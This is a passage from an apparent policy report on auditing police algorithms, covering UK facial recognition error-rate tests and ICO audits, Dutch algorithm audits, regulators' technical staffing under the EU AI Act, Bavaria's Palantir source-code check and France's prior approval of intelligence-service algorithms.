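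In the summer of 2022, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested police facial recognition at five deployments in London and Cardiff. 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets joined the crowds, wearing badges with barcodes. Staff scanned the badges each time a volunteer walked past the cameras, so the testers knew who had passed and when. This produced almost 4,000 recorded walks. NPL has since run the saved footage through other companies' software, which makes their results comparable.

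One of these products is Corsight's software, which Essex Police uses. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers compared the footage with a watchlist of about 180,000 police photos. At a threshold of 55 on the product's own scale, the software recognised the volunteers on the list in 89 per cent of their walks. All the recordings were made on bright, sunny days, and the testers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera.

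A University of Cambridge field study produced a much lower figure for the same software than the laboratory's 89 per cent. In Chelmsford, 188 actors walked past police vans during real deployments, and the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the threshold as 55, the same as in the laboratory's main result. The laboratory figure therefore does not show how many wanted people Essex Police will find on the street.

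### Differences between groups

Rare errors are especially hard to compare between groups. Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.005 per cent of faces in one group and 0.02 per cent in another, four times the rate. An auditor who tests 10,000 faces from each group would expect 0.5 errors in the first and 2 in the second. If errors are independent, more than one such test in four would show no gap or a gap in the wrong direction. With 100,000 faces per group, the auditor would expect 5 and 20 errors, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

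The National Physical Laboratory's Corsight test had this problem. At a threshold of 55, there were only seven false alerts, from three volunteers: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and classed the software as equitable at this setting. At 50, there were 21 false alerts from ten volunteers, and the difference was significant. The software wrongly flagged Black women on 2.67 per cent of their walks and white volunteers on none, so the laboratory classed it as not equitable at this setting for a watchlist of 18,000 people.

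Under the laboratory's criteria, any difference that is not statistically significant counts as equitable, which makes a small test easier to pass. Essex Police relied partly on this result when it said it was confident that a threshold of 55 was equitable, with "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes". Seven false alerts could hardly have shown a disparity, but they do not prove discrimination at 55 either, since all the false alerts for Black women came from one person.

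The Cambridge researchers also had few errors to work with. Black people accounted for four of their six false matches but only 23.8 per cent of the 2,251 observations, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this, but they called the finding suggestive. Their clearer result was that the system was significantly more likely to correctly recognise Black participants on the watchlist than participants from other groups. One of the researchers, Matt Bland, told Wilding and Booth that a Black offender passing the cameras was therefore more likely to be identified. The National Physical Laboratory found a similar pattern, with Black men recognised on 94 per cent of their walks and white men on 86 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. A force could not find this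 kind of inequality in its alert records, because they don't include the people the system misses.

Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge study and resumed them in April 2026. Biometric Update then reported a company announcement of 57 arrests and no false matches in 353,000 scanned faces. The laboratory's error rates imply about 60 false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000 people, or about six with 1,800. An auditor would therefore ask how long the watchlist was and what the company counts as a false match. The laboratory's estimate is also uncertain, since it rests on three people. There is no information in the announcement about people the system missed.

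### The threshold

A lower match threshold in facial recognition finds more of the right people but also produces more false matches. The best British figures on this trade-off concern searches of the Police National Database, in which officers compare a picture from, say, a doorbell camera with about 19 million custody photos. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

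The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the search software, made by Cognitec, using photos of the same 401 volunteers and a collection of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches, the collection contained another picture of the volunteer, and without a threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the collection, so every match was false.

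| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all volunteers | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The last four columns show the share of searches that returned at least one false match. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds the right person slightly more often, but almost all the additional false matches occur in searches for Asian and Black people. Among Black volunteers, the rate at 0.80 was 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men, a difference that an auditor would have missed by comparing ethnic groups without separating men and women.

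The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting the police use. In the laboratory's test, it reached that rate only at settings of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that the police were using settings at which these differences appear. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year. Police forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully argued against a measure that reduced the bias.

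The laboratory's figures may not match the errors in real searches. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while the police often have only a poor still from a security camera. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection. In its Corsight test, the National Physical Laboratory assumes that a watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts, provided false alerts are rare. By that rule, searches of the national database would produce many more false matches at the same threshold.

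The mix of people the police search for also affects the results. The testers searched for equal numbers from each group, and at a threshold of 0.70 Black women made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates. When the National Physical Laboratory adjusted the figures to match police arrests, their share fell to 9 per cent, while that of white men rose from 4 to 29 per cent. Because this adjustment does not make the software fairer to a Black woman whose picture the police submit, an auditor needs both calculations, one to compare how the software treats each group and one to estimate who ends up on the candidate lists.

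An auditor should also ask who chose the threshold, on what evidence, and whether officers can change it. Essex Police has published its reasons for choosing 55. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 in all but exceptional cases, and against going above 55 because the police would miss dangerous offenders. He thought 51 possible but doubtful, since it would find 1.7 per cent more people but raise the false alert rate by 0.23 percentage points. That would more than double the 0.17 per cent rate the laboratory had measured at 55.

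### Officers' review and the logs

When the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's results, it argued that people check every match. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The laboratory tested only the software, not these checks. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

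Checks by officers can fail. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom officers arrested over a break-in 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after a retrospective face search wrongly matched him with another person of South Asian heritage. To measure how often officers make this mistake, an auditor could give them searches with known answers, including some with no correct candidate, and count how often they pick the wrong person. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had asked the police inspectorate to examine the system.

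Some researchers think that tests of the software miss much of what matters. Between 2016 and 2020, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police ran a total of 79 live facial recognition trials. In the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards*, Karen Yeung criticises the forces for ignoring effects that arise from the people and organisations around the software. For example, officers who receive many alerts may check each alert less carefully.

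Auditors can use logs to examine what officers did in real cases. A useful log records the operator, the submitted picture, the threshold, the candidates and the officer's decision, and it connects the search to any arrest. Auditors normally have to take a sample. If officers accepted a wrong candidate in 1 per cent of searches, a random sample of 100 searches would contain no such case more than a third of the time, and a sample of 300 would contain none about 5 per cent of the time. The sample has to be random because a force that chooses the files itself may leave out the embarrassing ones.

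### Follow-up

Follow-up begins with a list of faults, each with a deadline and a person responsible for correcting it. It also includes retesting whenever the supplier changes the software, because earlier error rates may no longer apply. Essex Police asked Corsight to improve its software after the Cambridge study, and the company has since reported progress in reducing the differences. The laboratory's results cannot confirm this because they are for the earlier version.

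The Home Office responded to the Cognitec results by buying a different algorithm for the national database. It says independent tests found settings at which the new algorithm has no significant demographic variation. To judge this claim, an auditor would need to know how many errors the testers saw at those settings.

### The ICO's audits of five police forces

The ICO has audited five police forces that use face recognition. It audited them against data protection law, which requires any use of pictures of people's faces to be lawful, fair and proportionate (ICO, 2025). The ICO can compel an audit by issuing an assessment notice, but the first two forces, South Wales and Gwent, consented and agreed the scope with it. The notices on its website for two other forces, *Essex Police* (ICO, 2026) and *West Yorkshire Police* (ICO, 2026), also mention consent. The fifth force, Leicestershire,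 was not using live face recognition at the time, so the auditors examined only its retrospective searches (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) sets out the audit method. The auditors read selected policies, interviewed selected staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. They gave both live and retrospective face recognition a "high" assurance rating, the best result, and made 17 recommendations. Most of the key improvements they listed concerned paperwork problems, such as inconsistent retention periods and poor version control. They also found that the forces assessed every retrospective search afterwards and reported the statistics to oversight meetings.

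The auditors did not measure error rates, so a "high" rating describes the forces' procedures more than the accuracy of their software. The ICO warns that the rating may not be a comprehensive assessment and that readers should not compare the report with its other audits. The public also saw little of the evidence because the ICO published only a summary (Computer Weekly, *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*).

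Less than four months later, the ICO learned that the software behind the national database was biased. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. South Wales Police had searched that database 1,727 times in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, so the ICO had given its best rating to a force that used the biased software. Auditors who depend on documents and interviews can miss a test result that nobody mentions, so they should ask in writing for the results of every test of the software, including unpublished ones.

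The consent-based approach has advantages. Staff may speak more openly, and Winson writes in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the forces accepted or partly accepted all 107 recommendations from the five audits. But a force can influence the scope of an audit it agrees to, and one with serious problems may refuse. The ICO's later results were also less favourable than those for South Wales. Keaney said in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that the five forces complied inconsistently and still needed to improve significantly. Compliance was better for live face recognition than for retrospective searches, which attract less public attention because they don't involve a visible van in the street.

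In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, the British Home Office promised another supervisor, an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends public money, has examined a wider range of systems. Its auditors first wrote a framework of criteria, published in *Understanding algorithms*. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, the framework responded to growing public concern, especially after a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud.

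In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms. It chose them through a risk analysis and included as many parts of government as possible (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). Six of the nine did not meet the basic requirements. Six organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, and the office responsible for identity documents could not independently verify that its software judged passport photos correctly.

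The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) criticised the police for not checking their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecast where and when crime was likely, for bias. This finding concerns police procedures and doesn't show whether the forecasts sent too many patrols to some neighbourhoods. Answering that would have required comparing the forecasts with reliable crime figures. Police records are a poor substitute because officers record more crime where they patrol more. The auditors deliberately selected risky algorithms, so the results don't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fail.

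The police have since stopped using the system, according to a headline in NL Times (2023), although it is unclear how much the audit contributed to that decision. The same outlet reported in 2023 that the police would review the quality of all their algorithms. They had planned to re-evaluate RTI-G, a 2014 tool for predicting who would become violent, but doubted its usefulness and withdrew it instead. The withdrawal prevents new errors, but people the police had already assessed still do not know whether their scores were sound.

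The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The police reported 23, more than any other organisation. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks, and only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. The survey was broader than the court's 2022 audit but shallower, because the organisations described their own systems. The auditors saw an incentive for organisations to classify systems as low-risk, and could not count systems that an organisation had overlooked or chosen not to mention.

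## Technical capacity

Technical capacity is a supervisor's ability to examine AI systems with its own staff and equipment, or at least to commission such work and judge the result. For example, somebody had to compare the installed calculation with the intended one to find the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service's risk tool. An authority with a wide remit, full independence and access to every log will still learn little if nobody there can analyse the logs.

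### What Article 70(3) requires

Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires member states to give their national competent authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. These authorities are the market surveillance authorities and those that recognise notified bodies. Each must have enough staff "permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. The staff must also know the relevant technical standards and laws.

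Total headcount and legal expertise are poor measures of an oversight authority's technical capacity. If a woman complains that a face search wrongly linked her to a theft, a lawyer can decide whether the police were allowed to run the search. But a data engineer has to extract the record of the search from the logs, a statistician has to judge whether the provider's tests were large enough to support the stated error rate, and a security specialist has to check whether anyone could have altered the records. An authority with 200 lawyers and complaint handlers but none of these specialists could answer only the legal question.

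The Act does not say how many staff are enough. Each member state assesses this itself every year and reports to the European Commission every two years. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt text, Germany's digital ministry is responsible for that report, so a government department judges whether the government has given its supervisors enough staff. The words "permanently available" presumably rule out an authority that hires consultants for each case and has no experts of its own.

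Article 70(3) of the AI Act does not apply to a data protection authority that has no role under the Act. The Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to give such an authority the resources it needs, but does not specify any technical skills.

### Staff and budgets of data protection authorities

In January 2026 the EDPB (2026) reported to the Commission on how the Law Enforcement Directive had worked between January 2022 and August 2025. It wrote that supervising the police requires expertise in data protection and international cooperation, and a good understanding of the legal, technical and operational context of police work. It said most supervisory authorities' money and staff were "still insufficient".

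The authorities' workload has grown. National authorities and the EDPS jointly supervise the EU's large databases and agencies through a committee, which already covered Europol and the Schengen Information System, a database of alerts on wanted people and objects. According to the EDPB, the committee has recently taken on more systems, including the Visa Information System, the Entry/Exit System that records travellers' border crossings, and the network through which police forces search each other's databases.

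The law firm Alston & Bird reported from EDPB statistics that Germany's 18 data protection authorities had a combined budget of €94.8 million in 2021, by far the highest in the EU. Only 18 per cent of all authorities were content with their overall budget. The EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022) followed three similar data collections since 2019, so governments have known for years that authorities are dissatisfied with their resources.

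Budgets do not reveal how many engineers an authority employs. For that, ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse* has a count of technology specialists, which is also several years old:

| Country | Technology specialists |
|---|---|
| Germany (all authorities) | 101 |
| Spain | 36 |
| France | 28 |
| United Kingdom | 22 |

Germany's 101 specialists made up 29 per cent of the European total, which implies a total of about 350. The German specialists were spread over 18 authorities, an average of five to six each. They also had to deal with online shops, hospitals and social networks, so fewer were available to examine a police system.

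The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 representatives of data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. Many authorities struggled to regulate new technologies properly. FRA had found much the same in 2014, when most of the authorities it studied could not afford highly qualified specialists or modern tools for collecting and analysing evidence. It concluded then that the shortage affected their independence.

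Almost all of this evidence comes from the authorities themselves, which would benefit from larger budgets. But their complaint has hardly changed in more than a decade, and the size of their technical teams makes it plausible.

### What Germany's cost estimates cover

The Bundesregierung had to estimate the cost of its AI bill in March 2026, and its explanation is unusually detailed. It expected to need these new federal posts:

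| Body | New posts | Yearly cost | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | 43 | €12.5m | Market surveillance, complaints, advice, support for innovation |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | €2.5m | Cybersecurity, expert opinions, recognising assessors of biometric systems |
| ZITiS | 8 | €1.5m | Advising on AI in security agencies |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | €1.0m | Passing on reports of unsafe systems |
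| Federal data protection commissioner | 4.6 | €1.0m | Cooperation with the Federal Network Agency |

The costs include overheads, and the Federal Network Agency's figure leaves out a further €3 million in one-off spending.

Only some of the Federal Network Agency's 43 posts are for examining AI systems. The German government estimated the working time for each task. At 1,600 hours a year per person, this comes to about 18 posts for market surveillance, almost six each for handling complaints and approving tests under real conditions, four for the competence centre and about three for the regulatory sandbox. The remaining six or so cover smaller tasks such as imposing fines and answering enquiries.

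The 18 posts cover the AI chamber and all the other AI systems that the agency supervises, such as recruitment software. The estimate lists staff by civil service grade, not by profession, so it does not show how many will be engineers. The government also argues that market surveillance needs tools such as test software or test laboratories, but its explanation of the running costs for this task mentions only the IT system, training on AI and networking.

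The 4.6 posts for the data protection commissioner are for meetings with the Federal Network Agency, joint guidance and discussion of difficult cases. They do not cover inspections of the Federal Police's AI systems, although the commissioner remains responsible for them under data protection law.

Anyone who wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt text, the plan counts as approved if the authority has not replied within 30 days. If the authority is short of staff, a police tool could therefore be tested on live cases without anyone at the authority having read the plan.

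The estimate for the Länder is larger, at €33.1 million a year, but it gives little information about the police. About €26.1 million is for market surveillance. The government attributes this to existing product inspectorates, such as those for technical equipment or agricultural products, which now also have to check the AI in those products. In this explanation, it does not mention supervision of the Länder police forces, which the Länder must also organise. Another €5.2 million is for cooperation between authorities, part of which pays for ministries to comment on suspected breaches by the bodies they oversee.

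The German government extrapolated the figures for the Länder from a survey covering 76.5 per cent of their market surveillance, and it admits that federal bodies found it hard to estimate work they had never done. The country's regulatory control council, whose opinion the government attached to the bill, called the estimates particularly uncertain and asked the Federal Statistical Office to measure the actual costs soon.

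### Ireland's experience with technology companies

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has supervised AI for longer than most authorities, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, covers 2021 to 2025. Contacts about AI products rose significantly in that period, partly because of generative AI.

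The contacts are voluntary and separate from formal investigations. A company presents a planned product, and the staff recommend changes before the product processes anyone's data or reaches the European market. The Data Protection Commission compares this to a regulatory sandbox. Its observations concern transparency, the legal basis for using data, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions.

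The report is based entirely on the work of the Technology Multinational Supervision Unit, one of several units that each supervise a particular sector. The experience it describes therefore concerns only companies, not the police, the asylum office or the courts. Other units may have examined public bodies.

Some of what the staff learned would help them oversee a police system. Someone who has read many companies' risk assessments can recognise an evasive one and knows what to ask about training data. The cooperation would be harder to repeat. A company talks to the regulator early because an order after the launch could shut it out of a market, and a police force does not have that incentive. The staff have also worked mainly on consumer products, and a face search raises questions about thresholds and false matches that a chatbot does not.

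### Borrowing expertise

An authority with few engineers can get technical help from another authority. Germany's competence centre at the Federal Network Agency, which has four posts, supports other authorities with difficult decisions on request. The law as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt also tasks it with providing training and recommendations for inspections, which the bill did not include. This could help a small supervisor in one of the Länder, which might see only one or two police systems a year.

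The centre itself needs outside help. The Bundesregierung explains that the centre's staff often have broad knowledge but do not specialise in particular fields of AI, and that the centre must also cover the fields of some 20 EU product laws. It expects to need fewer outside experts once the staff have built up their own knowledge. One planned source of expertise on police software is ZITiS, which creates a conflict of interest.

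The AI Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. The panel works mainly on general-purpose models, but member states can call on its members for their own enforcement and may have to pay for their time. The German act allows both the AI chamber and the authorities of the Länder to call on them. A panel member could explain how a language model behind a police assistant tends to fail, but seeing the force's own records might require German security clearance, which takes time.

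Data protection authorities have their own Support Pool of Experts, which develops common tools and gives them access to outside specialists, according to an EDPB notice reproduced by Europrivacy. Contractors write some of the pool's documents, and the EDPB does not necessarily share their views. A supervisor that is not a data protection authority, such as the German chamber, would probably have to find its experts elsewhere.

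Outside laboratories can run tests as well as give advice. No data protection authority could assemble, for a single case, the volunteers and police pictures that the National Physical Laboratory used in its tests. The Bundesgesetzblatt text allows German market surveillance authorities to bring in third parties to help with technical work during inspections.

Borrowing technical expertise works only if someone at the authority can define the task. A laboratory asked whether software is secure will look for security flaws and will not report that the software links the wrong people. The Bavarian police's examination of their analysis platform is an example.

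### The source-code check for Bavaria's police

On 7 March 2022 the Bavarian State Criminal Police Office awarded Palantir, the supplier of Denmark's POL-INTEL, a contract for VeRA, an analysis platform that, like POL-INTEL, connects police data from different systems. According to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's press release *Herrmann* (2022), Palantir was the only bidder to meet the strict criteria in a Europe-wide tender. Interior minister Joachim Herrmann announced that an independent German research institute would fully examine the software and its source code before the police introduced it.

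The Bavarian police and their ministry, not the supervisor, commissioned the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, a public research institute, to examine the software, and they decided what it should look for. Critics had feared that the software might secretly send police data to Palantir, which had received money from the CIA and had worked for it. The Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter (BDK), a police union, describes the institute's task as checking the source code for malware and possible backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system.

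The interior minister planned to present the result to the Bavarian parliament on 8 March 2023, according to Euro Security. The BDK later wrote that the institute had completed the examination successfully. The union wanted the police to have the software, but others also reported that the check raised no objection.

A clean result is valuable. It makes a deliberate leak built into the software much less likely, which was the critics' most serious accusation. But it answers only one of the questions that a supervisor would have about the platform:

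| Question | Evidence needed | Part of the search for malware and backdoors? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code contain hidden functions? | The source code and the institute's report | Yes |
| Is the installed software the version the institute examined? | A comparison of the two programs | No, this needs a separate check |
| Can Palantir's staff reach the system from outside? | Network settings and connection logs | Partly; an ordinary maintenance login is not a backdoor |
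| Are the links the platform displays correct? | A sample of results compared with case files | No |
| May the police use this data for this purpose? | The law and the reasons for each search | No |

In a published written question, members of the Bavarian parliament (Bayerischer Landtag) asked how the police would ensure that the examined source code matched the software actually running, and whether an institute would examine the code again after each update. The match needs checking because computers do not run source code directly. A program called a compiler first translates it into executable files, which the police install. An examiner can check the match by compiling the examined code and comparing the result with the installed files, bit by bit. This works only if the supplier has set up the process so that the same code always produces the same files.

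An update can change the software the day after the check. This risk mattered beyond Bavaria because, as the BDK explains, the contract allowed the police forces of the other Länder and the federal government to use the platform without a separate tender. Deputies in the Landtag Baden-Württemberg asked their government how it would prevent the first update from leaking data after the original version had passed the check.

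Decisions outside the source code also determine much of what such a platform does. The police choose which databases to connect, which officers get access and what they may search for, so two forces could run identical software and treat a witness's record quite differently.

### What the Bavarian commissioner could verify

The police later tested VeRA with real personal data. Bavaria's data protection commissioner learned of this from the broadcaster BR, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Bavaria tests new police software with human data*. The commissioner said he had no meaningful documentation on the matter and opened an investigation.

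The interior ministry replied that the criminal police office had its own test system and rules on who could use it, and that a few Palantir employees worked on the system on site but had no remote access. At that point the commissioner could not confirm any of this. He could have checked the access rules by reading them, but he would have needed someone who could examine the network settings and connection logs to confirm that nobody had remote access. He would also have needed the institute's report to judge the source-code check, and someone able to see what it had left out.

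Whether the police could use real people's data in a test was a question of law that did not depend on engineers, and the same is true of the dispute that followed. heise online's *Palantir* reports that the police used the platform almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025, in some cases for property crimes. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, has since filed a constitutional complaint over the extent of the data analysis, according to heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*. The source-code check does not affect that complaint, because software without a backdoor can still analyse more data than the constitution allows.

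### Relying on the examined body's account

Critics of weak supervision argue that an authority without engineers ends up repeating what the police tell it. Checking a police claim that a system is accurate or secure requires examining data, logs or the software. If nobody at the authority can do this, it has to ask the police for an explanation or accept a report they commissioned. In either case, the police decide which questions get answered, and the authority's conclusion can be no more reliable than their account.

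The Bavarian case supports only part of this argument. The police side chose the institute's task, and the commissioner had to rely on the ministry's assurance about remote access. But his first problem was that nobody had told him about the test, and having engineers on his staff would not have solved that. It would have helped more if the police had been required to notify him in advance, or if he had inspected their projects on his own initiative.

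The ICO's audit of South Wales Police suggests that having engineers is not enough unless the authority lets them test the software. Even in an old ITPro count, the ICO had 22 technology specialists, more than most authorities in Europe. It still gave its best rating to a force that used biased software, without measuring the software's errors.

Some authorities cannot give a reliable account of their own systems. The Dutch office responsible for identity documents could not independently verify its software, and Essex Police relied partly on its supplier's test results. A regulator that asks such a body about error rates gets the supplier's account. The EDPB adds that data protection officers, who advise police forces from the inside and often deal with the regulator, may have limited access to operational information or too little training.

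The Dutch probation inspectors found the swapped formulas by checking the calculation, which takes patience and basic statistics more than advanced knowledge of AI. The National Physical Laboratory's findings show that a report can be reliable even when the body it examines benefits from a good result. The Home Office published error rates that embarrassed it, with enough detail on the method for others to recalculate them. By contrast, the Bavarian check addressed a narrow question, and the minister presented its result.

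Oversight authorities can also rely on the police's account for legal reasons. For its evaluation of the Law Enforcement Directive, the European Commission asked national authorities whether they had ever questioned a claim that a use of data fell outside EU law, for instance because of national security. According to the EDPB's summary of the replies, authorities in 23 member states had not. They may have had little reason to, but lawyers can challenge such a claim without engineers, so more technical staff would not change this.

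A supervisor cannot reasonably be expected to repeat every test. Financial and aviation regulators also work largely from documents that companies prepare, but their staff can tell when a document is implausible and order a closer examination. A supervisor of police AI needs at least the same ability, and therefore a few permanent specialists who can draw a sample of logs, compare software versions, write a laboratory's instructions and find the gaps in its report.

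The German estimates suggest what such a team would cost. ZITiS is to receive eight posts for a unit that will advise the security agencies on their AI systems, at about €1.5 million a year plus a one-off €850,000 for powerful workstations and analysis tools. The government did not plan a comparable team for the data protection commissioner.

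## Approving surveillance algorithms before use: the French precedent

Bavaria's data protection commissioner learned from a broadcaster that the police were already testing VeRA with real people's data. Prior approval, an independent check before anyone uses a system or carries out a measure, would have required the police to go to an independent body first.

Prior approval works best against faults in a tool's design. An examiner can see that a tool would draw on witness records it does not need, or that its search criteria would cover half a city. Changing the design at that point takes little work, and the tool has not yet flagged anyone wrongly. Prior approval matters most for secret surveillance, which leads to few complaints that could trigger a later review.

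Before a tool is in use, nobody knows how often it will flag the wrong people or whether officers will check its results, so the examiner has to judge a forecast. A review during use can measure both, but only after errors have affected people, and by then the agency may have organised its work around the tool.

Since 2015, French law has allowed intelligence services to run algorithms on telecommunications data, and an independent commission gives an opinion on each algorithm before they use it. Few countries have published as much detail about such a procedure.

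### What the European courts require

The French algorithms were among the measures at issue in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), named after the digital rights association that brought the case. In October 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data is a particularly serious interference, because it covers people with no connection to terrorism at all. It allowed such analysis under strict conditions:

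- The state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and the analysis lasts no longer than strictly necessary.
- A court, or an independent administrative body whose decisions are binding, can effectively review the decision to run the analysis.
- The criteria are specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and the state re-examines them regularly.
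- A person checks each match before the authorities take any measure against someone.
- The authorities inform the people they have identified once this no longer endangers their work.

The Court required review before the authorities collect a particular person's data in real time, except in urgent cases, but it did not say that the analysis must also be reviewed before it begins.

*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) concerned the directive that makes airlines hand over passenger data, which national units compare with police databases and with criteria set in advance. In June 2022 the Court held that the directive's word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. It feared that nobody could explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make it hard to check the match or challenge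 it in court. Even without self-learning, at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison in 2018 and 2019 turned out on individual review to be false matches.

The ruling does not ban all machine learning. A model that engineers train beforehand and then leave unchanged arguably meets the requirement, although its results may be just as hard to explain. Prior approval requires the ban on systems that rewrite their own criteria, because such a system soon differs from the one the examiner approved.

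The European Court of Human Rights, which also rules on national security matters outside EU law, decided *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* in May 2021. The case concerned bulk interception, in which British intelligence collected large volumes of communications and then searched them. The Court accepted the practice in principle but required "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, a body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent review must follow. The United Kingdom failed this test because a minister issued the warrants, the applications did not state the categories of search terms, and analysts could use search terms linked to an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

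### From proposal to authorisation

Article 32 of the French Parliament's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026 actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026) set the current French rules by rewriting Article L. 851-3 of the internal security code. The algorithms search connection data passing through telecoms networks (who communicated with whom, when and from where) for patterns that match parameters fixed in advance. A hypothetical example is a group of phones that are switched on for only a few minutes a week and always call the same foreign number. Jourda's opinion for the Senate's law committee, *Avis sur le projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026), describes the algorithms as finite sequences of instructions based on the intelligence services' operational experience. They are closer to a detailed set of rules than to the trained models behind face search.

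Only six specialised intelligence services can propose an algorithm, including the domestic and foreign services and the customs intelligence directorate. Designing one takes about eighteen months. The oversight commission, the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR), takes part in the design work, although the law does not require this. Its nine members are four parliamentarians, four senior judges and one telecommunications expert. According to Jourda, the CNCTR examines the parameters and how the algorithm works, and consults the service repeatedly until they have adjusted the parameters and sometimes the underlying model.

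The service then submits its formal request, and the commission's full membership gives an opinion. The parameters must be relevant and suited to the purpose. Stricter rules apply if the algorithm uses full web addresses, which can reveal what someone read or searched for.

The prime minister authorises the algorithm and can disregard the CNCTR's opinion. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, applied the 2020 EU ruling and found this arrangement unlawful. Parliament changed the law that summer. If the prime minister now authorises an algorithm against the CNCTR's advice, the case goes to the Conseil d'État, which normally has 24 hours to decide, and the algorithm cannot start until it rules. With so little time to examine a design that took eighteen months, the court has to rely heavily on the commission's analysis.

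The 2026 law also settles what happens if the CNCTR fails to give an opinion in time:

| Decision | Time for the opinion | If no opinion arrives | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm | 30 days | The Conseil d'État must rule before the algorithm starts | 2 months |
| New algorithm using web addresses | 45 days | The Conseil d'État must rule before the algorithm starts | 2 months |
| Renewal | 7 days | The prime minister can go ahead | 4 months |
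| Identifying a person after an alert | Up to 72 hours | The prime minister can go ahead | 60 days to use the data |

Under the old rules, the CNCTR had 72 hours to give its opinion on a new algorithm, and if it missed the deadline, the opinion counted as given. Jourda points out that nobody kept to this deadline in practice and that the commission already knew each design well, so the longer deadlines change less than they appear to. The new rule on silence is a bigger improvement because, except for renewals, the government can no longer benefit if the commission is overloaded.

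The Conseil d'État advised the government on the 2026 bill and rules on disputes over algorithms. One of its members, Vincent Mazauric, chairs the CNCTR, according to the foreword to the CNCTR's *Recueil des dix ans*. Different people perform these tasks, but a small circle of senior judges has considerable influence over the whole procedure.

### Running the algorithm and identifying people

The groupement interministériel de contrôle (GIC), a unit of the prime minister's office, runs the algorithms that the intelligence services request. It must immediately destroy all data that does not trigger an alert. The intelligence services cannot see the data an algorithm processes, and an alert does not identify the person whose data triggered it.

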